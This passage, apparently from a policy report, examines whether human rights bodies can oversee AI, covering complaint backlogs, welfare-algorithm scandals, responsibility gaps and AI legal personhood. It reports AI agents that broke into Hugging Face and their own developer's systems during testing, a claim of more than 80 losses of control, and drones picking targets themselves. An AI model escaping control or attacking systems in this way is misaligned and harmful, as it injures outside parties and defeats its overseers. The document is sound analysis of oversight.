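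Other disagreements are about what counts as power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, replies that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep this kind of formal authority after losing any real influence. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to get their influence back. By that test, an ombudsman whom ministers ignore may still be worth keeping, because a later parliament could give the office real power more easily than it could build a new one.

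A more basic objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could control both the technology and the public debate about it.

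He is right that the theory doesn't account enough for resistance, though he admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Threats to strike also work only while employers need the workers. If resistance is the main safeguard, human rights bodies should pay special attention to the rights to protest and form unions, and do so soon.

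### Whether watchdogs could gain as much as rulers

AI could strengthen not only governments but also the people who check them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AI. Such a delegate might have spotted the confusion over Lena's name on the day her payments stopped and sent the agency the evidence.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether governments could use AI that automatically obeys court orders, answers subpoenas and reports abuses to the legislature. In some ways, such AI would be a better witness than a human. It could hand over a full record the same day, whereas Caballero testified years after the kidnappings and had to persuade judges that he had been more than a driver.

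The three lawyers doubt that the balance will take care of itself. One institution can control data centres and AI models much more easily than it can control millions of skilled people, and a president can act faster than a divided Congress. The American government's April 2026 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The UN's human rights committees were still waiting for simple translation tools in February 2026. But the lawyers acknowledge that AI has yet to transform the executive branch, and that slow, stubborn bureaucracies also obstruct good policies.

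O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch get Congress's approval before using advanced AI for the work most open to abuse. He also describes a recent case in which a court restrained the government. On March 26, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

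Lena's parliament could set similar conditions. Before paying for a new benefits system, it could require the software to give the ombudsman its records on request and to restore payments as soon as a court orders it. Someone outside the ministry would have to check after every monthly update that those features were still there.

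## Whether investigation and judgment can keep pace with AI

The UN's human rights committees work far too slowly to check a benefits system after every monthly update. In November 2026, ISHR reported that the committee covering Lena's right to social security may soon review each country only once every 14 years. Her agency's supplier would update the system 168 times in that period.

Human rights procedures are based on the assumption that most harms can be remedied later. This is the easiest of the four assumptions to test, because the institutions publish detailed figures on their caseloads and delays.

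### Committees that meet less and less

AI accounts for hardly any of the delay at the UN. The organisation has been short of cash since 2018, largely because some governments pay their dues late, and it has saved money by cancelling meetings. According to ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026), Türk said the committees lost 30% of their meeting time in 2025, or 28 weeks. UN staff, however, told the committees' chairs that the loss was 40% in 2025 and 43% in 2026. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) also gives 40% for 2025, and reports that the committees reviewed roughly 30% fewer states as a result. They postponed 185 decisions on complaints in 2025 and more than 100 in 2026.

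The shortage also makes itself worse. The UN gives each committee meeting time according to how many state reports it received over the previous four years. Governments that expect to wait four or five years for a review have little reason to hurry with a report, so fewer reports arrive and the committee gets less time. Staff showed the committee chairs that the number of reports had fallen sharply since 2019, though one chair thought the pandemic explained part of the drop. Clearing the reports already waiting would take almost four years, about twice as long as in 2023, even if no government sent another.

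Complaints like Lena's face a different problem, a shortage of both meeting time and staff. The UN's funding formula allots a week of committee meetings for every 23 complaints. According to ISHR and its partners, this allows 1.3 hours to decide each one and nothing for the 6.8 hours of work before registration. More meetings alone would not be enough, because under the formula each week a committee spends on complaints also requires about 70 weeks of work by a mid-level UN official, or three weeks per complaint. The UN already lacked the staff to use all of its meeting time, and states have since cut 18 of the committees' posts.

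Even so, the committees were reducing their backlog until recently. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2024), counted 1,899 complaints under consideration in June 2024. A year later the number was down to 1,530 (OHCHR, *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2025). The UN then cancelled the committees' last round of sessions for 2025, and by January 2026 the number had risen to 1,604.

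*HRTB Weekly Update 1* lists 845 of these complaints as ready for a decision. At 23 a week, the committees would need about 37 weeks of meetings to decide them. With enough staff and no other work, they could have decided three quarters of these complaints in the 28 weeks they lost in 2025.

Many of the people waiting probably have a good case. In March 2026, the Human Rights Committee ruled on the substance of 34 complaints and found a violation in every one, according to UN Geneva (2026). It declared another 11 inadmissible.

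Visits are harder to speed up than paperwork. In 2025 and 2026 the UN paid for only one country visit a year by each special rapporteur, instead of the usual two. Its subcommittee on the prevention of torture, which inspects prisons, made four visits in 2025. Ninety-six states have agreed to such visits, so visiting them all at that rate would take 24 years. Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, points out that inspectors cannot make up for a cancelled prison visit online. AI could help them prepare for a visit and write it up, but inspectors still have to go into the cells and talk to the prisoners.

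The UN's funding problems show little sign of improving. The General Assembly amended a longstanding rule on June 30 to ease the cash crisis, but severe problems remain, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). In November, ISHR found no new measures in the draft resolution on the committees, which repeated promises states had made two years earlier.

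Better-funded committees would be much faster, so these figures do not prove that people are too slow to oversee AI. But if AI caused a surge in complaints next year, the existing committees would have to handle it.

### Complaints written with chatbots

If Lena's payments stopped today, she might well ask a chatbot what to do. It could suggest an ombudsman she had never heard of and write the complaint for her. That would help Lena, but someone at the ombudsman's office would still have to read the complaint.

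The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than in 2024. The office believes complaints rose partly because AI tools had recommended it to people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The office has about 75 staff, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

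The number of inquiries rose much less, by 19% to 492. Working backwards from these percentages, the office received about 1,220 extra complaints but opened only about 80 extra inquiries, or one for every 15 complaints. In 2024 it had opened about one for every five or six. The additional complaints were probably weaker on average, and the office is trying to reduce the number that fall outside its remit. But it has only 75 people, so a shortage of staff may explain part of the gap.

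British figures suggest that many of the new complaints are justified. Complaints rose at six UK ombudsman schemes between 2022–23 and 2024–25, according to *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO). They rose by 16% in Wales and 42% at the Housing Ombudsman, while PHSO's own caseload grew by 25%. The four schemes with published rates upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints. In Scotland, complaints rose by 39% and the share upheld also rose.

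The share of complaints upheld is an imperfect test of whether chatbots are mainly producing worthless complaints. One might expect it to fall if they were, but ombudsmen generally filter out the weakest complaints before they investigate. PHSO's contact centre received more than 123,000 enquiries in 2024–25, and the office accepted 9,692 complaints for consideration. Many weak submissions could therefore keep front-desk staff busy without affecting the share upheld.

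The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) and its Scottish and Welsh counterparts have all noticed more complaints written with AI, but nobody knows how many there are. PHSO also attributes the rise in complaints to overstretched public services and greater public awareness of ombudsmen. It is commissioning research because it does not yet understand the causes well enough.

Australia's Fair Work Commission is a workplace tribunal that also hears claims of discrimination and sexual harassment. It estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years, and attributes this to several causes, including AI, tight budgets and more people representing themselves. According to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026), the Commission received 44,039 cases between July 2025 and April 2026, almost as many as in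 the whole previous year. At that rate, the full-year total would be about a fifth higher than the year before.

The length of each case is part of the Commission's problem. AI makes it easy to write long, polished submissions that are generic or wrong, and staff have to work through them to find the actual dispute. In New Zealand, a tenant used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer. The tenant had a valid complaint, but the tribunal awarded only $80.

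Oversight bodies should count these kinds of complaint separately, because they need different responses. When a chatbot helps someone with a strong case who would otherwise have given up, that is a gain for human rights, and the institution needs more investigators. When a strong case is buried in thirty pages of irrelevant law, a stricter complaint form might help. The Fair Work Commission has drafted guidance that would require people to disclose their use of AI, which would at least let it count such cases. Complaints sent to the wrong office should need only a few minutes each, and software could redirect most of them.

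### How the European Court shortened its queue

The European Court of Human Rights has more cases than any UN committee and has handled them much better. In 2025 it received 10% more applications but cut the number pending from 60,350 to 53,450, the lowest in 20 years, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026).

The Court sorts applications into seven categories. Urgent cases, such as those where someone's life is at risk, come first. Cases that reveal a widespread problem or raise an important general question come second, and complaints of killing, torture, slavery or unlawful detention come third. Other promising cases come fourth and repetitive ones fifth. The last two categories are for applications that look inadmissible.

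The judges put extra resources into the top three categories, and the number of pending cases there fell by 20% in 2025, to 10,757. Among the lowest-ranked cases, single judges reject hopeless applications as soon as staff identify them. Repetitive cases made up 56% of the backlog, and committees of three judges decide many of these in groups. In 2025, the committees' 622 judgments covered 5,985 applications.

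Lena's case would probably fall into the fourth category, where people used to wait a very long time. Nearly 18,000 of these cases were pending at the start of 2021, and about 6,650 five years later. The European Court of Human Rights looks for "impact" cases in this category, meaning cases that raise legal issues that matter beyond the applicant. It had identified 125 among those pending. A complaint about an AI agent that nobody can trace might well qualify.

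But as the Court reduced its backlog, the number of applications it decided by judgment fell by 35% from 2024, while the number it declared inadmissible or struck out rose by 21%. Large groups of cases explain some of this change. In 2025, the Court rejected or closed many applications about detention conditions in Romania, and it decided only 1,100 priority applications against Russia by judgment, compared with 5,298 the year before. Almost half of the pending applications (25,425) were still waiting for a first examination by a committee or chamber of judges.

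### What a surge would do to the queue

The backlog follows a simple sum:

next backlog = present backlog + cases received − cases decided

For 2025, this gives 60,350 + 31,800 − 38,573 = 53,577. The Court reports 53,450, and the difference probably comes from rounding.

The backlog had climbed back to 59,800 by October 31, 2026, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026). That reversed nearly all of the Court's earlier progress, but the rise is probably temporary, because the judges decide a great many cases at the end of the year. In November and December 2025, the Court received about 4,300 applications and decided about 12,100. Working backward from those figures, the backlog was about 61,400 at the end of October 2025, slightly higher than a year later. If the Court finishes 2026 as it finished 2025, it will end the year with about 52,000 or 53,000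 cases, close to the number it started with.

The Court could still fall behind. In the first ten months of 2026, it received 22% more applications than in the same months of 2025 and sent 55% fewer (4,731) to governments for a response. The number of applications waiting for three-judge committees rose from 38,300 to 46,600.

Suppose that applications to the Court rose by 54%, as complaints to the European Ombudsman did in 2025, and that the judges decided the same number of cases as in 2025. The middle row of the table, which applies the 22% rise to a full year, is also hypothetical.

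| Scenario | Backlog at start | Received | Decided | Backlog a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 60,350 | 31,800 | 38,573 | 53,450 |
| Hypothetical: 22% more cases than in 2025 | 53,450 | 38,796 | 38,573 | 53,673 |
| Hypothetical: 54% more cases than in 2025 | 53,450 | 48,972 | 38,573 | 63,849 |

If the Court maintained its 2025 output, new cases could rise by about 21% before its backlog started to grow. If they rose by 54%, the backlog would grow by about 10,400 a year and nearly double to 105,000 in five years.

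The effect would depend on what kind of cases arrived. In 2025 the number of new applications that looked inadmissible rose by 15%, while the number of stronger ones fell by 1%. Single judges kept up by deciding 24% more cases than the year before. They could probably handle many more weak applications, especially with software to help sort them. The Court's staff also turned away 8,300 files before they reached a judge, nearly all for failing to meet the formal requirements. The sum does not include these files. A surge of well-founded cases would be much harder to absorb, because each needs a response from the government and a reasoned judgment.

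Chatbots would also affect the Court more slowly than they affected the Ombudsman. Anyone can complain to the Ombudsman after approaching the EU institution concerned, but the Court requires people to go through their national courts first. A good case that someone starts today with a chatbot's help may not reach the Court for several years. National courts and ombudsmen would see the increase first, which would give the Court some warning.

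### Orders that cannot wait

The European Court of Human Rights handles requests for interim measures separately from ordinary cases, so its backlog matters less to someone who needs an urgent order. The court can decide these requests very quickly. In June 2022, it stopped Britain from sending an Iraqi asylum seeker to Rwanda on the day of his flight.

More people are asking for such orders. The Court made 2,701 decisions on requests for interim measures in 2025, 65% more than in 2024. It granted 222, about one in twelve, and refused 495. The other 1,984 asked for things that interim measures do not cover. If chatbots encourage people to mark everything as urgent, the Court will find it harder to identify someone who is about to be put on a flight out of the country that evening.

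The UN committees also put urgent cases first. Of the 306 complaints they registered in 2025, 166 involved interim measures. The committee on enforced disappearances also has an emergency procedure for asking a state to search for a missing person. It has registered 2,210 such requests since 2012 and closed 538 of them after the person was found, alive in 420 cases. But 657 of the committee's urgent cases were waiting for follow-up in January, according to *HRTB Weekly Update 1*.

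If Lena were about to lose her home, a judge might be able to grant an interim measure ordering the government to keep paying her until her case was over. Normally, the order would protect only her, and the agency could go on stopping other people's payments until they obtained their own orders. When a system makes the same mistake thousands of times, the remedy needs to cover everyone affected.

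### One judgment for thousands of people

The European Court has such a remedy, called a pilot judgment. When thousands of people complain about the same problem, the judges choose one or a few of the cases, identify the underlying fault and tell the state to fix it for everyone. They can put the other cases on hold. The first pilot judgment, *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), concerned compensation for property that Polish families had lost when the country's borders moved after the Second World War. Nearly 80,000 people had similar claims. Poland passed a new compensation law the following year, and the Court later closed the related cases.

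This procedure could suit AI very well. If the benefits system mistook ten thousand people for someone else, the Court could examine the matching rule once and order the government to correct every case. One ruling would then replace thousands, which the backlog calculation doesn't account for because it is based on past output.

*Burmych and Others v. Ukraine* (2017) shows what can happen when a state does not cooperate. Ukraine often failed to pay money its own courts had ordered it to pay. The European Court issued a pilot judgment in 2009, but the problem continued and people kept applying. In 2017 the judges voted ten to seven to strike out more than 12,000 of these cases together and pass them to the Committee of Ministers.

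The Court decided 15,595 applications by judgment that year, compared with 1,927 in 2016, and its backlog fell from 79,750 to 56,250. *Burmych* accounts for about half of that fall, but the applicants received neither compensation from the Court nor a ruling on their own complaints. A backlog can therefore shrink because an institution has stopped dealing with people, even if it has not helped them.

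Pilot judgments work because everyone in the group has much the same problem, but an AI benefits system that changes every month might stop one person's payments because of her name and another's because of his address. Before the judges could choose a representative case, somebody would have to establish which version of the software had handled each claim. By the time they ruled, the agency might say it had replaced the faulty version years earlier, and the Court would have to decide whether the new one had the same fault.

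### How fast the harm grows

Even if all these institutions cleared their backlogs, Lena's agency could still check its two million claimants in one night and wrongly stop payments to 10,000 of them before anyone could complain. An ombudsman could not prevent this by handling complaints faster.

A faster ombudsman could still prevent many later missed payments. Suppose all 10,000 people complained the next morning. At PHSO, they would wait an average of 67 days for an assessment and miss two more monthly payments. In Scotland the average is 25 days, so an ombudsman might look at the problem before the next payment was due. If that persuaded the agency to correct the error at once, those people would avoid 20,000 missed payments between them.

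Institutions therefore have to act before the damage gets much worse or becomes permanent, but they do not have to match the speed of the software. The time available varies a great deal. Someone without an income may have a few weeks before the rent is due. An asylum seeker may have a few hours before a flight. If an AI agent publishes Lena's medical file, there may be no time. The speed of AI matters most in cases like the last, where procedures that begin with a complaint are of little use.

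Software can also make the remedy faster. Once a judge had ordered the agency to repay everyone, the system that stopped 10,000 payments overnight could restore them just as quickly. Getting that order would take longer, and errors in welfare systems can continue for years before anyone obtains such an order, as they did in the Netherlands and Australia.

The law could also slow the agency down. In many countries, an appeal against certain official decisions suspends them until the appeal is heard. The European Court requires this for some deportations. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), it held that an asylum seeker who feared torture needed an appeal that would automatically suspend his removal.

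If the same rule applied to benefits, Lena could object to the agency's letter and keep receiving her money while she waited. A delay would then cost the agency more than it cost her, which would give the government a good reason to pay for more judges. But the agency would also pay some people who no longer qualified, and it might never recover that money. Nearly everyone who received such a letter might object, since chatbots could write the appeals.

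The rule would help Lena because the agency has to tell her when it stops her benefit, but it would not help people who never learn that the software has made a decision about them.

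## Whether harm can be detected and traced to someone answerable

Lena could complain because she learned from the agency's letter what had happened and who had done it. A more capable system could hide either fact.

The best evidence on detecting harm comes from welfare systems far simpler than any modern AI model, because courts and inquiries have established what officials knew and when. There is much less evidence on tracing harm to someone answerable, and most of it is from the summer of 2026.

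### Three welfare systems that oversight was slow to stop

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic simple enough for a schoolchild to check. From 2015, the government compared people's annual earnings, as recorded by the tax office, with the income they had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If it had no fortnightly pay records, it divided the annual figure by 26. For example, if someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, the averaging assigned her A$1,000 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She had earned nothing in those fortnights, but she appeared to have failed to declare A$13,000. More than 400,000 people received debts calculated this way.

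Lawyers in the social services department advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals came to the same conclusion. The tribunal did not publish such decisions and the department did not appeal them, so other people with the same kind of debt never heard about them. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness but did not call it unlawful, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid, with the government's consent.

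The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began at about the same time. In 2014 the tax authority, which also pays benefits, stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. Parents with small errors in their paperwork had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority also used a model that scored applications for risk. Amnesty International showed in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

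In March 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate the first group of parents. Her managers set the advice aside, and it did not become public until 2020. The National Ombudsman investigated the case of 232 families and reported in August 2017 that the authority had treated them far too harshly. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had for years upheld the all-or-nothing repayments, and did so until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

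SyRI, another Dutch system, combined records on taxes, benefits, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not tell people when the system flagged them. Privacy groups and a trade union sued on everyone's behalf, so they did not need to find a victim first. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the judges a brief in support. The government refused to disclose how the risk model worked. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because the secrecy made it impossible to check the system.

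| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 2015 | 2014 at the latest | After the rules took effect in 2014 |
| First official warning | December 2014, government lawyers | March 2017, the authority's own lawyer | 2014, data protection authority |
| First independent body to object | March 2017, benefits tribunal | August 2017, National Ombudsman | 2014, data protection authority |
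| Binding ruling | November 2019, Federal Court | October 2019, Council of State | February 2020, District Court of The Hague |
| Redress | Refunds from 2020, and another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | €30,000 or more per family, promised in December 2020 | The system ended, with no payments |

In each case, somebody noticed the problem years before anybody stopped it. Robodebt continued for 32 months after an independent body first objected, and the Dutch parents waited 26 months after such an objection for the Council of State to change course. Better detection alone would not have shortened these delays much, because the people who had detected the problem could not make the government listen.

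These cases show how long a government can defend a simple mistake against its own lawyers, an ombudsman and a tribunal. They don't show that people cannot understand automated systems, since lawyers understood Robodebt before it started. A more capable system might not have averaged anyone's income, but greater capability would not stop governments from defending mistakes. An agency might well defend a system for longer if nobody could prove it wrong with simple arithmetic.

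Harm may also be harder to detect and trace in future cases. Most victims of Robodebt and the childcare scandal knew about the harm because they received a demand for money, and it was clear which government to sue.

SyRI is the most encouraging of the three cases for overseeing AI that officials cannot understand. The judges never saw the risk model, but they ruled against the government because it had not given them or the public enough information to check whether the system was fair. Other courts could treat an incomprehensible system the same way, provided someone knows the system exists and has standing to sue.

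### How the July 2026 break-in came to light

Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described its models' actions as "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve a test.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to discover the intrusion. The company said its own AI systems had detected it and helped reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions in hours instead of days, according to the Free Press Journal's *Explained*. But when the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose AI agent was responsible.

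OpenAI worked that out four days later, partly by luck. On July 19 it identified an attack on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help with stolen login details its investigators had come across, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew these dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

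Four days is very fast by the standards of human rights investigations. But the agents had also attacked OpenAI, their own developer, which gave the company a reason to investigate. OpenAI also had records of what its agents had been doing, and it chose to admit their role. If any of these conditions had been missing, Hugging Face might still not know who broke in.

California later said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model normally counts only if it kills or injures someone. An agent's change to Lena's benefits record would probably fall below the same threshold, even if she lost her home as a result. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation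 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers at the time (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

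California sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the lawsuit, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI would not give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

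OpenAI disputes this account. It says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and tightened its safeguards. It also says every major AI lab faces the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

If the figure of 80 is right, it matters more for detection than the break-in does. Hugging Face noticed one incident because it was the victim. Outsiders could hardly have counted the rest, many of which may have harmed nobody. The attorney general has asked for each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as a single violation by one company, the total would be $200,000. So an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably have more effect.

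No human rights body took part in any of this, and it's hard to see what one could have added in the first week. A national human rights institution might have been useful in August, when somebody needed to ask what would have happened if the agents had entered the servers of a hospital or a benefits agency.

### Killings by drones that choose their own targets

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian military investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of a New York Times investigation. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused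 by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that Ukraine regards these as the first civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone of this kind.

The Times published its investigation seven weeks after the deaths. Investigators had traced the drone's parts some of the way. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. Such a trail may end with a reseller who did not know what the computer was for.

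Ukraine appears to have done the same earlier. In June a Ukrainian arms manufacturer claimed that drones had attacked soldiers on their own in a trial near Bakhmut (ntv, *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben*, 2026). Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, on the Swiss news site watson, added that the drones had killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry, and that the trial had taken place two years before the claim. So the public seems to have learned of the first such killings from an arms manufacturer, long after they happened.

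Neither account is neutral, since Ukraine has reason to accuse Russia and the manufacturer has reason to promote its product. The wreckage is better evidence than the manufacturer's claim, but even a well-preserved onboard computer may not show whether a person was watching the flight and could have stopped it.

Russia remains answerable for the drone it launched and cannot excuse the deaths in Zaporizhzhia by blaming its software. But the families could not take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, because it left the European Convention in September 2022. A criminal court would have a different problem because it has to convict a person. The operators directed the drone but, if the investigators are right, did not pick the final target, and the programmers may not have known the petrol station existed.

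### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually deserve blame only for things they knew about and could control. With an ordinary machine, the user is responsible if she ignores the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if she follows it and the machine still goes wrong. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither the manufacturer nor the user could predict or prevent. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of what they did.

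One reply is that somebody chose to run the machine. California makes this argument in its lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed. If that's right, it doesn't matter that nobody foresaw the agents' exact route to Hugging Face. The gap in responsibility would then remain only where running the machine was reasonable, which developers will find harder to argue from now on. Anthropic, Meta and other companies can't call the next incident unforeseeable, because they have already reported similar ones during tests, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*.

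In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias treated several different problems as one. Suppose again that an agent working for a stranger altered Lena's benefits record. Nobody may deserve punishment, which they call a culpability gap. Nobody may be able to tell Lena why it happened (a gap in moral accountability), or the minister may be unable to explain it to parliament (a gap in public accountability). The people who built the agent may never have thought it was their job to protect people like her, which is a gap in active responsibility.

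One of these can exist without the others. Robodebt's officials could have explained the averaging to anyone, and many people deserved blame for it. A court may be unable to fairly convict any programmer or operator for the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, but Russia still owes the families an explanation. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), doubts that there is a gap, because people can be held responsible by making them explain themselves or put things right, as well as by blaming them.

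Human rights bodies can handle cases without an identifiable culprit better than criminal courts can. Since Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras (1988), states have had to investigate the harm and compensate the victims even when nobody can say who caused it. Treaty bodies have more trouble when nobody can explain how the harm happened, because they have only the two parties' written accounts.

### Four ways to make someone answer

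Lawyers and researchers have suggested several ways to make sure that someone answers for what an AI agent does. All of them look reasonable for a bank or a benefits agency, but an agent that runs on downloadable weights, the files that make up a trained model, is a harder case. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, where the developer cannot watch it, keep records or switch it off. Suppose such an agent changed Lena's record and nobody knows where the computer is.

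Strict liability would make the operator or developer pay without proof of carelessness, as many legal systems do for harm caused by dangerous animals. Victims could then win civil claims despite the culpability gap. The European Union has moved in this direction with a revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, though judges can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for them to prove one.

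The directive would do little for Lena. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not missed benefit payments on their own. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not apply to whoever released the model. A government could remove that exemption, but doing so would discourage the release of open models, including those that human rights organisations might want to run on their own computers to protect witnesses.

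Another approach is to require every agent to have a named operator who agrees in advance to answer for it. This would have helped in the Dutch and Australian scandals, where responsibility was spread across departments and a minister could plausibly say that nobody had passed on the lawyers' advice. But someone hiding from the police will not register as an operator. The most a government could do is require companies that rent out computing power to identify operators, since they usually know who pays them. This would still miss agents that run on their operators' own hardware.

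Registered identities work more like number plates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, possibly including who is behind it. The benefits database could then block any agent without an identifier and log those it let in. If a registered agent made the change, Lena's lawyer would know within minutes whom to contact.

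The men who kidnapped Manfredo Velásquez drove a vehicle without plates, and nobody stopped them. Identifiers for AI agents likewise help only if every system checks them before granting access, and an agent that hacks into a system can bypass the check. It might also steal a registered agent's identity and lead investigators to an innocent company. Identifiers would still let investigators set aside most ordinary traffic and search the unidentified rest more easily.

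### Legal personhood and the off-switch

The remaining idea is to make the AI itself answerable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which could then owe compensation for damage they caused. Companies already have a similar status and can be sued. But a company pays from its assets, so an AI person would need money or insurance. Its developer might also set up a separate AI person with no money for each risky project.

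Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish corporate personhood from a much stronger kind. A state creates companies and can dissolve them, so an AI with corporate status already has an off-switch. Human beings are "natural persons", whose basic rights no state may take away. Alexander and Simon write that a future AI that was sentient and able to govern itself might have a claim to this stronger status, including something like a right to go on existing. They do not think today's models qualify, and they don't recommend building any that would.

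Several prominent figures in AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fear that such rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that the law already restricts the liberty of people with full human rights, for example through quarantine and detention before trial. They compare an off-switch to these measures because it suspends the system but preserves its weights and state, so it can be restarted later. Permanently deleting the system would be much harder to justify. They also argue that people keep their right to protection from harm by AI, which can outweigh an AI's interest in running without interruption.

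The argument is persuasive about the law, at least for a system in a known data centre. Alexander and Simon add that an AI with rights may be more willing to cooperate, and that switching off a cooperative system after some paperwork could be easier than fighting one that has no rights and nothing to lose. This is a guess about how future systems will behave that nobody has been able to test.

But their proposal was never meant to identify who altered Lena's record. A judge cannot suspend an agent that nobody can find. If its operator has copied the weights to twenty computers, suspending one copy leaves nineteen. Due process would be awkward too, since it generally requires notice and a hearing, and a court would have to decide which of the copies to notify.

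| Remedy | When the operator is known | When the agent runs on downloaded weights in an unknown place |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The victim need not prove carelessness | There is nobody to sue, unless the law reaches the developer |
| A named operator | One person or company has to answer | The operator ignores the rule, though a server company may know who pays |
| Registered identities | Records link the act to an owner | A database can turn the agent away, but not if it breaks in |
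| Legal personhood | The agent's own money or insurance can pay | Nobody can seize its money, give it notice or suspend it |

None of the four finds the stranger. Lena's best hope of an explanation, like Hugging Face's, is that the system the agent entered kept good enough records to show what the agent did. Those records might not identify anyone, but they would prove that she had not changed the file herself, which is probably what she needs most when she asks for her money back.

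Governments could also arrange compensation that doesn't depend on finding who is to blame. In Britain, motor insurers have paid for decades into a scheme that compensates people hit by untraceable drivers. AI developers and large users could pay into a similar fund for victims of untraceable agents. The fund would help Lena pay her rent, but it would close none of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, and the stranger would be free to do the same thing again.

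### Who is allowed to look

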